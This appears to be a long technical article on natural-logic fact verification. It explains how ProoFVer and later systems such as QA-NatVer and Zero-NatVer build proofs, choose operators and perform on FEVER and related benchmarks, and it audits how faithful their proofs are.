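The "refuted" column is the least intuitive. Suppose the evidence is that Stimpy is a cat, and one alternation has led to "Stimpy is a dog", which the evidence refutes. Forward entailment could then lead to "Stimpy is an animal", which the evidence no longer refutes, so the automaton moves to the "not enough information" state. Reverse entailment could lead to "Stimpy is a poodle", which is still refuted. Negation gives "Stimpy is not a dog", which is supported.

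ProoFVer replaces cover with independence. The table shows that this matters only once a proof has reached "refuted", where cover would lead back to "supported". From "supported", both relations lead to "not enough information".

No operator leads out of "not enough information", so a single independence operator assigned by mistake decides the verdict, whatever the other steps are. Angeli and Manning note that a system working with probabilities can stay in its current state and lower its confidence instead of moving to this one. Zero-NatVer, the system in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024), prompts a language model for its proofs, and several operators often seem to fit the same pair of spans. It then picks one by a fixed order of priority that starts with equivalence and negation, partly to avoid reaching "not enough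 information" by mistake.

### Which span replaces which

In the definitions above, $x$ is the evidence span and $y$ is the claim span. The order matters because forward and reverse entailment have opposite effects. A ProoFVer proof starts from the claim and replaces its spans with evidence spans, from left to right, but the operator describes the relation from the evidence to the claim.

One of Krishna and colleagues' examples is the claim "Southampton F.C. is a soccer team". The proof replaces "is a soccer team" with the more specific "is a professional association football club". The operator is forward entailment, because a professional football club is a soccer team, and the verdict is "supported". If the claim had contained the longer phrase and the evidence only "is a soccer team", the operator would have been reverse entailment and the verdict "not enough information", because a soccer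 team need not be professional.

*QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023) uses the same direction and chooses operators by asking a language model yes-or-no questions. To test for forward entailment, it gives the model the evidence span as a premise and asks whether the claim span holds.

The same logic applies to text in the claim or evidence that has no counterpart in the other. When a proof inserts information found only in the evidence, the operator is normally forward entailment, since the evidence is more specific than the claim. When it deletes part of the claim that the evidence doesn't mention, the operator is often reverse entailment, which Krishna and colleagues paraphrase for readers as "incomplete evidence".

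### Two proofs, step by step

Krishna and colleagues' main example is a claim that a certain work is a short story, checked against evidence that it is a novel. The proof has three steps:

| Step | Claim span and evidence span | Operator | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | supported |
| 1 | two spans with the same meaning | equivalence | supported |
| 2 | "is a short story", "is a novel" | alternation | refuted |
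| 3 | two names for the same entity | equivalence | refuted |

The verdict is "refuted", which anyone who knows the table can work out from the operators. The proof also shows where the verdict changed, so a reader who thinks the work could be both a short story and a novel knows to dispute step 2.

Suppose the claim had ended with "published in the 1920s" and the evidence with "published in 1925". The fourth operator would be forward entailment, which is correct for these spans. But forward entailment changes the verdict from "refuted" to "not enough information", even though the work is still not a short story. If the date had come first in the claim, the same operators would have ended in "refuted".

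The order of the proof steps can change the verdict. MacCartney and Manning observe that different orders usually give the same result, and that when they don't, the worst outcome is typically a less informative result. Natural logic does not prescribe an order. ProoFVer works from left to right because BART generates text that way, and QA-NatVer also runs its proofs from left to right.

The verdict "not enough information" is better justified for the claim "Prague Castle feeds over 1.8 million visitors annually". The evidence is that the castle attracts that many visitors, and attracting people neither entails nor excludes feeding them.

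| Step | Claim span | Evidence span | Operator | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | supported |
| 1 | Prague Castle | Prague Castle | equivalence | supported |
| 2 | feeds | attracting | independence | not enough information |
| 3 | over 1.8 million | over 1.8 million | equivalence | not enough information |
| 4 | visitors annually | visitors annually | equivalence | not enough information |

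Three of the four spans match exactly, so a system relying on word overlap might well have accepted the claim. In the proof, those matches cannot make up for the missing information about food.

Splitting the claim in the wrong places can also produce independence. Aly and colleagues give an example for the claim that Janet Leigh was incapable of writing. One proof pairs "was incapable" with "She also wrote four" and "of writing" with "books". Neither pair makes much sense, so both are labelled as independence and the verdict is "not enough information". Pairing "was incapable of writing" with "She also wrote four books" gives negation, and the verdict becomes "refuted". QA-NatVer therefore tries spans of several lengths and scores the resulting proofs against one another. When Aly and colleagues removed this feature, accuracy on FEVER fell from 64.0% to 56.3%.

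### Where the calculus fails

Krishna and colleagues publish three incorrect ProoFVer proofs that illustrate known limits of natural logic. ProoFVer should have refuted all three claims. The automaton followed its table correctly each time, so it did not cause the errors.

The claim "Psych is neither a drama nor comedy" contradicts the evidence that *Psych* is a "comedy drama" television series. ProoFVer split the claim into "Psych", "is neither a drama" and "nor comedy", and assigned them equivalence, negation and negation. The first negation changes the verdict to "refuted", and the second changes it back to "supported". Two negations should cancel when one applies to the other, as in "not nonhuman", but here neither applies to the other, and each denies a different genre.

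The operators are wrong because they were chosen as if each span stood alone. Under MacCartney and Manning's projection rules, a negation that affects only one part of a combined description weakens to alternation. For example, "living human" and "living nonhuman" exclude each other, but a rock is neither. Two alternations would have given "not enough information", which is still wrong but would not have marked a false claim as supported. The proof would reach the right verdict if it treated "is neither a drama nor comedy" as one span and paired it with "comedy drama", which gives a single alternation. ProoFVer allows spans of up to seven words, so it could have produced this proof.

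In the claim "Hot Right Now is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh", the word "mistakenly" reverses the meaning. The evidence describes the song as a single by DJ Fresh. ProoFVer paired "is mistakenly attributed" with "is a single by" and chose the forward entailment operator, so the verdict was "supported". Krishna and colleagues found that deleting "mistakenly" from the claim leaves the operators, and therefore the verdict, unchanged.

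This is also a wrong choice of operator. A song that is by DJ Fresh cannot be mistakenly attributed to him, so the correct operator was alternation, which would have led to "refuted". The calculus can handle such words. MacCartney and Manning assign alternation between "former student" and "student", and between "he pretended he was sick" and "he was sick". But they have no complete list of words that behave like this, and most modifiers do not. A red car is still a car, for example, so a system that treats "mistakenly" like "red" will miss its effect.

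The last claim is that North Vietnam existed from 1934 to 1940 and at no other time. The evidence gives 1945 to 1976. ProoFVer compared 1934 with 1945 and 1940 with 1976, and assigned alternation to both pairs. The first alternation leads to "refuted", and the second then leads to "not enough information". A final step for "and at no other time" could not change that verdict.

The problem here is that natural logic can represent that two years differ, but not that one is earlier than the other or that a start and an end form a period. Treating the whole range as one span would help only if it had already been established outside the calculus that the two periods don't overlap. Comparing single years can also lead to the opposite error. The evidence supports the claim that North Vietnam existed in 1950, but a proof that paired 1950 with 1945 and assigned alternation would refute it.

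A stronger model can do the missing calculation itself. In an example from Strong and colleagues, the claim is that *Oliver Twist* was published before *The Pickwick Papers*, and the evidence dates the novels to 1837 and 1836. The language model in Zero-NatVer pairs "was published before" with both dates and notes that *Oliver Twist* came later. The system searches this note for signs of support or refutation, uses the result to narrow down the possible operators, and reaches the verdict "refuted". The note is not part of the proof, so a reader sees the two dates and an operator and has to redo the comparison to check it. Such calculations are routine when the evidence is a table, and *TabVer* (Aly and Vlachos, 2024) later extended natural logic to that case.

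## Training BART to write proofs

BART needs examples of proofs to learn from, and FEVER contains none. Writing proofs by hand for its 145,449 training claims would have taken too long, so Krishna and colleagues wrote a program that builds them from FEVER's data and several language resources. They then fine-tuned BART to write similar proofs for new claims.

### Pairing claim spans with evidence spans

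The program first uses an existing tool to split the claim into short phrases, then merges any phrase that has no content words with the next one. A second tool aligns the claim with each evidence sentence, word by word. For each claim span, the program takes the aligned evidence words and any words between them, so that the evidence span is continuous.

When the similarity score between a claim span and the closest evidence span falls below a threshold, the program writes "DEL" in place of the evidence span, which means the proof deletes that part of the claim.

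Claims that need several evidence sentences are harder. If a claim span matches words in more than one sentence, the program generally keeps the most similar match. The proof must also move from one sentence to another, and Krishna and colleagues use Wikipedia's links to connect them. In one of their examples, only a link on the words "Spanish Empire" connects the two evidence sentences. No claim span matches those words, so the program adds them as a separate step where the proof moves to the second sentence, writing "INS", for insertion, in place of the claim span.

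FEVER has no evidence sentences for claims with the verdict "not enough information". For these, Krishna and colleagues used the sentences their retriever found, because ProoFVer would later get its evidence from the same retriever.

### Assigning the operators

With six operators to choose from, a proof with $n$ steps has $6^n$ possible operator sequences, or 7,776 for five steps. The program begins with the steps that it can settle one at a time:

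| Step | Operator |
|---|---|
| The spans are identical | equivalence |
| The spans differ only by an extra negation word | negation |
| An insertion or deletion contains a negation word | negation |
| Any other insertion | forward entailment |
| Any other deletion | reverse entailment |
| The paraphrase database PPDB lists the pair | the relation given in PPDB |

The negation words come from two lists, one of very common words and one of words with negative sentiment. The sentiment list is a crude choice because many unpleasant words don't reverse the meaning of a sentence.

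If these rules don't settle a step, the program compares individual words. For ordinary words, it uses relations from WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning. For named entities, it uses Wikidata, a structured database that covers many of the same subjects as Wikipedia. It assigns equivalence to two names for the same entity. Krishna and colleagues also chose operators by hand for the 500 most common Wikidata relations in their aligned data. For example, Wikidata lists the genre of *The Trial* as "novel". Replacing "The Trial" with "novel" makes a claim more general, so the operator is reverse entailment. Replacing "novel" with "The Trial" gives forward entailment.

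For other pairs of entities, which are related only indirectly, the program builds a hierarchy from Wikidata's "instance of", "part of" and "subclass of" relations. If a path of at most three links leads from one entity up to another, as from the film *Rashomon* to "work of art", the program treats the higher one as more general. It assigns alternation to two entities that share a parent, such as *Rashomon* and *Inception*, and independence to connected entities that are too far apart. Krishna and colleagues give "novel" and *Rashomon* as an example of independence. Alternation would arguably be more accurate for that pair, since a film is not a novel, but the rule depends only on the distance between the two entries.

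### From six candidates to one

The claim linked to the Spanish Empire has a five-step proof, and the rules fill in four of the operators:

| Step | Type of step | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | identical spans | equivalence |
| 2 | no rule applies | unknown |
| 3 | insertion of "Spanish Empire" | forward entailment |
| 4 | identical spans | equivalence |
| 5 | identical spans | equivalence |

FEVER's verdict for this claim is "supported". The program tries each operator in step 2 and uses the automaton to find the verdict that would follow:

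| Operator in step 2 | State after step 2 | State after step 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | supported | supported | supported |
| Forward entailment | supported | supported | supported |
| Reverse entailment | not enough information | not enough information | not enough information |
| Negation | refuted | not enough information | not enough information |
| Alternation | refuted | not enough information | not enough information |
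| Independence | not enough information | not enough information | not enough information |

Only equivalence and forward entailment lead to the correct verdict, so the program discards the other four.

To choose between these two, it uses FEVER's annotation logs, which record the original Wikipedia statement behind each claim and how the annotator altered it. Comparing the claim with the original statement shows that the altered words are in step 2. Krishna and colleagues also made a table of the expected operator for each combination of alteration and verdict. For example, a negated claim should have negation somewhere in its proof, and a supported paraphrase should have equivalence. The table gives forward entailment for this claim, which leaves one candidate.

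Filtering by verdict left exactly two candidates for 93.59% of claims. The automaton's transitions may explain this. From the state "supported", exactly two of the six operators lead to each verdict, so two candidates remain if only one operator is missing and all the other steps are equivalences. Equivalence is common, accounting for 183 of the 354 operators in 68 FEVER proofs that Aly and colleagues wrote by hand. For 2.55% of claims, the filters left no candidates, and Krishna and colleagues assigned the operators themselves.

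They also tried choosing arbitrarily among the candidates that passed the verdict filter, without using the logs. Every training proof still led to the correct verdict for its claim, but BART's accuracy on FEVER's development set was 58.29%, compared with 80.23% for the full method.

The likely reason is that two operators can be interchangeable in one proof but not in another. Suppose BART learns from arbitrary choices to label some paraphrases as equivalence and others as forward entailment. This makes no difference while the automaton is in the state "supported". But if an earlier step has refuted the claim, equivalence preserves that verdict and forward entailment changes it to "not enough information". A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the operators are correct. Aly and colleagues later had people check the operators directly.

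The logs exist only because FEVER's annotators made their claims by altering Wikipedia sentences, so claims from speeches or social media posts have no such record. Krishna and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict the alteration from the claim, evidence and verdict. They based it on KEPLER, a variant of RoBERTa with added knowledge from Wikidata, and varied how many logged alterations they trained it on. One version still used the logs to identify the altered words, while in the other the program only made sure that the expected operator appeared somewhere in the proof.

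| Logged alterations used | Classifier accuracy | ProoFVer accuracy, altered words known | ProoFVer accuracy, altered words unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 69.07 | 66.73 | 64.65 |
| 6,000 | 74.02 | 72.41 | 68.86 |
| 18,000 | 79.67 | 76.23 | 74.25 |
| 60,000 | 84.85 | 79.67 | 78.61 |

Even 1,800 logged alterations, about 1% of the training set, beat arbitrary choice by more than six points. With 60,000, ProoFVer came within two points of its full accuracy without knowing which words the annotators had altered. ProoFVer can therefore depend much less on logs, though the classifier still needs some logged alterations to learn from.

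### Generating only valid proofs

Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of BART on the finished proofs. The input is the claim followed by all the retrieved evidence, and the target is the proof as a string of text. Curly brackets enclose each claim span, square brackets enclose each evidence span, and an operator follows. The proof for the claim that Southampton F.C. is a soccer team looks like this, with the operators in words:

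> {Southampton F.C.} [Southampton F.C.] equivalence {is a soccer team} [is a professional association football club] forward entailment

Without constraints, BART might skip part of the claim, use a word that isn't in the evidence or omit a bracket. ProoFVer prevents this with constrained decoding, which rules out any token that would make the proof invalid. BART still computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but the decoder can choose only from those allowed at that point. The technique comes from GENRE, a BART model that links names in a text to the right entities, and Krishna and colleagues built their code on GENRE's.

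The brackets determine which tokens are allowed. After an opening curly bracket, BART has to copy from the claim, and after an opening square bracket it has to copy from the evidence. After a closing square bracket it has to write an operator. Here is how it would write the second triple of the Southampton proof, if each word is treated as one token:

| Position | Allowed tokens | Token written |
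|---|---|---|
| 1 | { | { |
| 2 | "is", the next word of the claim | is |
| 3 | "a" or } | a |
| 4 | "soccer" or } | soccer |
| 5 | "team" or } | team |
| 6 | }, because the claim has no more words | } |
| 7 | [ | [ |
| 8 | any word of the evidence, or DEL | is |
| 9 | any word that follows "is" in the evidence, or ] | a |
| 10–13 | any word that continues the span as it appears in the evidence, or ] | professional, association, football, club |
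| 14 | "based", the next word of the evidence, or ] | ] |
| 15 | any of the six operators | forward entailment |

A span ends where BART writes the closing bracket. At position 3, for instance, BART could have closed the claim span after "is". To look up the allowed words quickly, the decoder stores every span of one to seven words in two prefix trees, one for the claim and one for the evidence. In a prefix tree, spans that begin with the same words share a path, so the branches at the current point are the words that can come next.

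Claim spans must cover the whole claim in order. Evidence spans can come from any sentence in any order, and BART can leave most of the evidence unused.

These constraints ensure that the automaton can always compute a verdict and that the proof cites only words that appear in the evidence. A free-text generator such as E-BART guarantees neither. Even with the constraints, BART can pair unrelated spans, choose the wrong operator, or quote "a novel" from a sentence that says something is not a novel. It also has the whole claim and all the evidence as input when it chooses an operator, so the choice may not be based on the two spans in the triple.

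### Accuracy on FEVER

Krishna and colleagues compared ProoFVer with three neural classifiers. KGAT, by Liu and colleagues, treats the evidence sentences as nodes in a graph and passes information between them. CorefBERT, by Ye and colleagues, uses the same design with a language model trained further to identify which expressions refer to the same thing. Stammbach's system combines a strong retriever with a classifier based on DeBERTa, another relative of BERT. ProoFVer used Liu and colleagues' retriever by default, and a second version used Stammbach's.

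| System | Retriever | Test accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProoFVer | Liu and colleagues | 79.25 | 74.37 |
| CorefBERT | Liu and colleagues | 75.96 | 72.30 |
| KGAT | Liu and colleagues | 74.07 | 70.38 |
| ProoFVer | Stammbach | 79.47 | 76.82 |
| Stammbach's system | Stammbach | 79.16 | 76.78 |

The FEVER score counts a supported or refuted verdict only if the system also returns a complete set of correct evidence sentences. *Fact-checking as a conversation* (Vlachos, 2022) reports that the best score rose from 64.21% in the 2018 competition to 68% a year later and 76.89% in 2022. In their paper that year, Krishna and colleagues reported that their system had the highest verdict accuracy on the FEVER leaderboard at the time and the second-highest FEVER score.

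ProoFVer was only 0.31 points more accurate than Stammbach's system, but even a tie would have been a good result because ProoFVer has to predict labels from its explanations alone. T5 lost up to 11 points under the same restriction in Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiments, which used free-text explanations. ProoFVer was at least as accurate as classifiers without the restriction.

Neither score takes the proof into account. Accuracy depends only on the verdict, and the FEVER score adds a check on the retrieved sentences. A proof that quotes an irrelevant sentence gets full credit if the verdict is right and the retriever also found the correct evidence.

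Three restricted versions help to explain where ProoFVer's accuracy comes from:

| Version | Restriction | Development accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | none | 80.23 | 79.25 |
| Aligned | BART can quote only evidence that the alignment tool has matched with the claim | 79.83 | 77.16 |
| Majority vote | BART writes a separate proof for each evidence sentence, and the most common verdict wins | 78.71 | 74.18 |
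| Aligned and restricted | the tools fix the claim spans and offer five evidence spans for each | 77.42 | not reported |

The chunking and alignment tools produced the spans in the training proofs, but BART did better when it could choose its own spans. It had evidently learned to divide and match sentences more flexibly than those tools.

Majority voting lowers accuracy most when a claim needs several sentences of evidence. For example, a sentence that places the Rodney King riots in Los Angeles County can't by itself support a claim about the most populous county. On the 1,960 development set claims that need more than one sentence, the default version got 67.45% right, compared with 60.1% with voting. On the other 18,038 claims, the difference was less than a percentage point.

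### Symmetric FEVER

High accuracy on FEVER may partly reflect shortcuts such as treating "did not" as a sign of refutation. Schuster and colleagues built Symmetric FEVER to remove the benefit of such shortcuts. They took a claim and its evidence from FEVER, then wrote a new claim and new evidence with the same verdict but a contrary fact. Swapping the evidence between the two claims gives two more pairs with the opposite verdict. Slightly shortened, one set looks like this:

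| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | Roth is an English actor and director. | supported |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | Roth is an American actor and director. | supported |
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | Roth is an American actor and director. | refuted |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | Roth is an English actor and director. | refuted |

Each claim appears once with each verdict, so a system that ignores the evidence will get exactly half the pairs right. Knowing Roth's real nationality doesn't help either. Schuster and colleagues made 956 pairs this way from 239 original ones. Two people checked 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended verdict 94% of the time. The dataset has no pairs with the verdict "not enough information".

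Krishna and colleagues used a larger version with 1,420 pairs and kept 712 for testing. They tested each system after training on FEVER alone, and again after fine-tuning on the other 708 pairs. They also measured how fine-tuning affected accuracy on the original FEVER development set, this time giving the systems the correct evidence instead of retrieving it.

| System | Symmetric FEVER, before fine-tuning | Symmetric FEVER, after | FEVER, before fine-tuning | FEVER, after |
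|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProoFVer | 81.70 | 85.88 | 89.07 | 86.41 |
| CorefBERT | 68.49 | 85.45 | 88.26 | 78.79 |
| KGAT | 65.73 | 84.94 | 86.02 | 76.67 |

Before fine-tuning, ProoFVer led CorefBERT by 13.21 points. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples almost closed this gap, but both classifiers lost more than nine points on FEVER, while ProoFVer lost less than three. Krishna and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the absence of the "not enough information" verdict from the fine-tuning pairs. A classifier can fit those pairs partly by no longer choosing that verdict. ProoFVer has no separate verdict output to adjust, so it would have to change how it assigns operators. L2 regularisation, used to limit forgetting, recovered some of the lost accuracy for all three systems, and ProoFVer remained ahead on both datasets.

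A system can get both pairs with the same claim right only if it changes its verdict when the evidence changes. ProoFVer can do this only by changing its operators, so its score is good reason to think that BART often takes the evidence into account when choosing them. But the test doesn't check whether the proof puts the contradiction in the right place. A proof that assigned alternation to "actor" instead of "English" would still refute the claim and count as correct.

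Natural logic systems can be robust with much less training. Aly and colleagues report that QA-NatVer, trained on 32 examples, scored higher on Symmetric FEVER than the fully trained ProoFVer. Perhaps a model can't learn FEVER's shortcuts from so few examples.

ProoFVer's advantage was far smaller on FEVER 2.0, a set of claims from a competition in which participants tried to fool existing systems. After fine-tuning on other claims from the competition and on Symmetric FEVER data, ProoFVer got 82.79% of 766 claims right, compared with a previous best of 82.51%, a difference of about two claims.

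### Stability when irrelevant evidence is added

Retrievers usually return some irrelevant sentences along with the useful ones, and these can mislead a system because they often share words with the claim. Krishna and colleagues introduced the stability error rate to measure this problem. It is the percentage of claims for which additional evidence changes a verdict of "supported" or "refuted". For a system $f$, a claim $c$, evidence $E$ and additional evidence $E'$, an error occurs when

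$$f(c, E) \in \{\text{supported}, \text{refuted}\} \quad \text{and} \quad f(c, E \cup E') \neq f(c, E).$$

The idea is that a system should return one of these verdicts only when it has enough evidence, and that further sentences should then not change the verdict. ProoFVer's rate was 6.21% with the default retriever and 5.73% with Stammbach's. The classifiers' rates were 9.36% for Stammbach's system, 10.27% for CorefBERT and 12.35% for KGAT.

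A low rate is desirable only if the system uses its evidence. A classifier that reads only the claim would have a perfect rate of zero, because added sentences could not change its verdict. ProoFVer's low rate is unlikely to come from ignoring the evidence, given its score on Symmetric FEVER. The measure also counts an error when a system corrects a wrong verdict after receiving better evidence.

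The rate also doesn't depend on the explanation. If an irrelevant sentence led BART to quote different evidence and choose different operators, but the verdict stayed the same, ProoFVer would still count as stable.

### Overlap with human rationales

Krishna and colleagues compared the content of the proofs with human rationales, which are the words in the evidence that justify a verdict. They derived these from the annotation logs instead of asking people to highlight them. If an annotator created a claim by removing words from a Wikipedia statement, the removed words count as the rationale when they appear in an evidence sentence. One claim is that "the grave digger" selected *No Country for Old Men* as the best film of 2007. The annotator had removed "National Board of Review", so this phrase is the rationale. The test used 300 development claims whose rationale was a single continuous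 phrase.

ProoFVer's own rationale consists of the evidence spans in its proof, leaving out any span marked as equivalent and any word that is also in the claim. For Southampton F.C., this leaves "professional association football club", while the human rationale is only "football club". Two of the four words match, so precision is 0.5. Both human words are present, so recall is 1. The F-score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

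$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67.$$

Across the 300 claims, ProoFVer's F-score was 93.28 out of 100. For CorefBERT and KGAT, Krishna and colleagues used the evidence words with the highest attention weights, which gave F-scores of 87.61 and 86.42.

Krishna and colleagues tried several cut-offs for the classifiers, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and kept the best result for each claim. This favoured the classifiers, because in practice no one would know which cut-off was best. But the training data favoured ProoFVer. The program that built its training proofs used the same logs to find the altered words and assign an operator to them, so BART, unlike the classifiers, had been trained to mark the kind of words that the test counts as correct. The scores don't separate the effect of this training from the effect of natural logic.

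An explanation with high overlap is plausible, but it may not be faithful. For example, a model that refuted the Magic Johnson claim because of the words "did not" could still highlight "13 seasons" and get a perfect score.

One way to test faithfulness is to change the words in a proof's spans and check whether the operators change too. ProoFVer fails this test on the DJ Fresh claim, where removing "mistakenly" did not change the operators. Krishna and colleagues also asked people to predict ProoFVer's verdicts from its proofs, but people may predict correctly only because the proof makes the verdict obvious.

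### FEVER-style verification since ProoFVer

ProoFVer's results depend heavily on its training data. When Aly and colleagues trained it on only 32 FEVER claims, it was 27.8 points less accurate than QA-NatVer, which reached 64.0% with the same number of claims. They also point out that resources like PPDB and WordNet exist mainly for widely studied languages, so the method is hard to repeat in other languages.

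Training on FEVER also transfers poorly to claims from other sources. In 2024, Strong and colleagues tested the trained ProoFVer on claims about climate, science and public health, and on Hover, a dataset of artificial claims that need several pieces of evidence. They compared it with Zero-NatVer, which prompts the language model Llama3-8B to build a proof, and with the same model asked directly for a verdict. Neither had additional training for the task. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

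| Dataset | ProoFVer | Zero-NatVer | Llama3-8B, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER | 43.35 | 51.12 | 58.58 |
| SciFact | 49.16 | 58.33 | 57.00 |
| PubHealth | 61.22 | 70.01 | 78.18 |
| Hover | 57.89 | 60.27 | 57.00 |

Zero-NatVer beat ProoFVer on all four datasets, and the direct verdicts beat ProoFVer on three. This is not a fair test of the two ways of building proofs, because Llama3-8B is much larger than BART. The last two columns are a better guide to the effect of requiring a proof, because both use Llama3-8B. The model did worse with a proof on climate and health claims, and slightly better on SciFact and Hover.

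FEVER was also easier than the tasks that followed it. Vlachos describes FEVEROUS, a successor with 87,000 claims whose evidence may be in tables as well as text. In its 2021 competition, 12 teams scored between 2% and 27%.

By 2026, a general-purpose model can check claims against documents with only a prompt. In Si and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.2 almost matched their specially trained model, so it is hard to justify training a separate model on 145,449 claims for accuracy alone. FEVER is also now a doubtful test of general-purpose models, because its claims and verdicts have been public since 2018 and may be in their training data. Strong and colleagues warn that Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens of training data probably included some of the datasets in their own tests.

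## What a proof explains, and later ways of building it

Anyone with the automaton's table can follow how the operators in a ProoFVer proof led to the verdict. But a neural network, BART, chose those operators, and the proof doesn't show why it chose them.

### What the guarantee covers

Krishna and colleagues call their proofs faithful by construction because the verdict depends only on the operators, and the proof shows all of them. They contrast this with highlighting or summarising the evidence, which doesn't guarantee that the displayed text influenced the verdict.

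The argument holds for the step from operators to verdict. Let $x$ be the claim and evidence, $G$ the proof generator, $\pi$ the proof, $o_1, \dots, o_n$ its operators and $A$ the automaton. ProoFVer computes

$$\pi = G(x), \qquad y = A(o_1, \dots, o_n).$$

Unlike the label predictor in a free-text pipeline, the automaton can't respond to an explanation's phrasing.

The formula for $y$ doesn't include the spans, so replacing every span in a finished proof with nonsense while keeping the operators would leave the verdict unchanged. The spans help to explain the verdict only if BART used them to choose the operators. Nothing in the design ensures that it did, since BART has the whole claim and all the evidence as input.

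For the claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers, a model that compared the spans would pair "did not play for" with "played point guard for" and write the negation operator. A model that had predicted "refuted" because the claim contains "did not" could write the same proof. The verdict follows from the negation operator in both cases, so the guarantee holds, but only the first model would respond to a change in the evidence.

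Aly and Vlachos acknowledge this gap in their later natural-logic system, TabVer, writing that its proofs "do not fully explain the production of the proof". In their example, the claim is "Some birds do not fly" and the evidence is "Not all birds fly". The most detailed correct proof pairs "Some do not" with "Not all" and labels the pair as equivalence. The only difficult step is the reasoning that connects the two phrases, and it happens inside the network, so the proof does not show it.

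### An audit of the operators

If an operator came from comparing two spans, it should be correct for those spans. Aly and colleagues recruited people from outside their team to check this for 20 claims, each with one proof from ProoFVer and one from their own system, QA-NatVer. They balanced the sample across the three verdicts and used only claims for which both systems gave the same verdict. Three people judged each of the 114 operators, and all three agreed on 84.8% of them. QA-NatVer's operators were correct in 87.8% of cases and ProoFVer's in 63.4%.

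This surprised Aly and colleagues, because ProoFVer's verdicts were almost ten points more accurate than QA-NatVer's. The proofs in the sample had about three steps each. If errors fell at random, about a quarter of ProoFVer's three-step proofs would have no errors ($0.634^3 \approx 0.25$), compared with about two thirds of QA-NatVer's ($0.878^3 \approx 0.68$). Errors probably cluster in difficult claims, which would raise both figures. The sample was also small, at twenty claims, and the two systems did not always divide a claim into the same spans, so the people checking the proofs were not always judging the same pairs.

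A faulty proof can still produce the right verdict because the automaton maps many operator sequences to the same state. With six operators, a three-step proof has 216 possible sequences. According to the transition table, 20 of them end in "supported", 28 in "refuted" and 168 in "not enough information". So when the evidence is insufficient, most random sequences would lead to the correct verdict.

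Aly and colleagues then looked at pairs with identical claim and evidence spans, which should be trivial because the answer is always equivalence.

| Operator assigned to identical spans | ProoFVer | QA-NatVer |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | 8,233 | 17,774 |
| Independence | 1,274 | 0 |
| Reverse entailment | 193 | 0 |
| Forward entailment | 84 | 0 |
| Alternation | 48 | 0 |
| Total | 9,832 | 17,774 |

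ProoFVer chose the wrong operator for about 16.3% of these pairs. In one proof it failed to mark "Highway" as equivalent to "Highway", but the verdict was still correct.

Aly and colleagues suggest that ProoFVer learned shortcuts to the right verdict from its noisy training proofs. The program that built those proofs kept operator sequences that led to FEVER's verdict, so every training proof ended with the right verdict even when some of its operators were wrong. BART therefore learns to reach the right verdict more reliably than it learns to choose the right operators.

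The errors on identical spans fit this hypothesis. The program always assigned equivalence to identical spans, so BART can't simply have copied these errors from its training data. Of the 1,599 errors, 1,274 (80%) are independence, the operator that leads to "not enough information" from any state. BART may sometimes detect from the whole input that the evidence is insufficient, and then output independence at whatever step it has reached. This is only an inference, and some cases may have another explanation. The same word can refer to different things, for instance if the evidence sentence is about another highway, and independence would then be a reasonable choice.

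### Three checks on a proof

These findings suggest some checks that readers can make for themselves. One needs only the proof, and the others require running the system again.

| Check | Correct behaviour | Known result for ProoFVer |
|---|---|---|
| Find pairs of identical spans | The operator is equivalence | Wrong for about 16.3% of pairs |
| Delete a word that reverses the meaning of a span, such as "mistakenly" | The operator for that span changes | No change for the DJ Fresh claim |
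| Swap the evidence for a sentence that states a contrary fact | The operator changes at the step with the altered fact and stays the same elsewhere | 81.70% of verdicts correct on Symmetric FEVER, with no figures for individual steps |

For the last check, the reader needs to look at the operators as well as the verdict, because the verdict can be right even if the proof puts the contradiction at the wrong step.

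The verdict may still be right when a proof assigns the wrong operator to identical spans, but the error is a good reason to distrust the rest of that proof. Passing all three checks is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the operators respond to the particular words the reader changed.

### QA-NatVer asks about two spans at a time

QA-NatVer addresses the problem by limiting what the network receives when it chooses an operator. It first splits the claim into short spans and aligns each one with the evidence. It then puts five yes-or-no questions to a language model, one for each operator except independence. For the claim that Anne Rice was born in New Jersey and evidence that she was born in New Orleans, the questions about the last pair of spans are:

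| Operator | Question |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | Is "in New Jersey" a paraphrase of "in New Orleans"? |
| Forward entailment | Given the premise "in New Orleans", does the hypothesis "in New Jersey" hold? |
| Reverse entailment | Does "in New Jersey" entail "in New Orleans"? |
| Negation | Is "in New Jersey" a negation of "in New Orleans"? |
| Alternation | Does "in New Jersey" exclude "in New Orleans"? |

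QA-NatVer picks the operator with the most probable "yes", or assigns independence if every answer is "no". Here only alternation should get a "yes", which leads to the verdict "refuted".

Since each question contains just the two spans, the answer can't depend on anything else in the claim or the evidence. This makes the spans a much better explanation of the operator than they are in ProoFVer. The language model can still take shortcuts. For example, if a claim span contains "did not", it might answer "yes" to the negation question regardless of the evidence span. The choice of which spans to pair can also depend on text outside them, because another network makes that choice and reads whole sentences.

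To give the questions enough context, QA-NatVer also merges up to four neighbouring spans. A claim with five short spans yields 14 spans of various lengths, which can be combined into 15 different proofs. To choose among them, Aly and colleagues add two scores. One is the average probability of the operators in the proof:

$$s_p = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q(\text{yes} \mid c_i, e_i, o_i).$$

Here $c_i$ and $e_i$ are the claim and evidence spans in step $i$, and $Q$ is the probability that the language model gives to an answer, combined over several wordings of the question. Independence has no question of its own, so it counts as 0.5, the lowest possible value. The other score is

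$$s_v = Q\big(A(o_1, \dots, o_n) \mid c, E\big).$$

To compute $s_v$, QA-NatVer gives the language model the whole claim $c$ and all the evidence $E$ and asks directly for a verdict. $s_v$ is the probability of the verdict that the proof leads to. QA-NatVer then selects the proof with the highest $s_p + s_v$.

Suppose that two proofs are left, with these invented scores:

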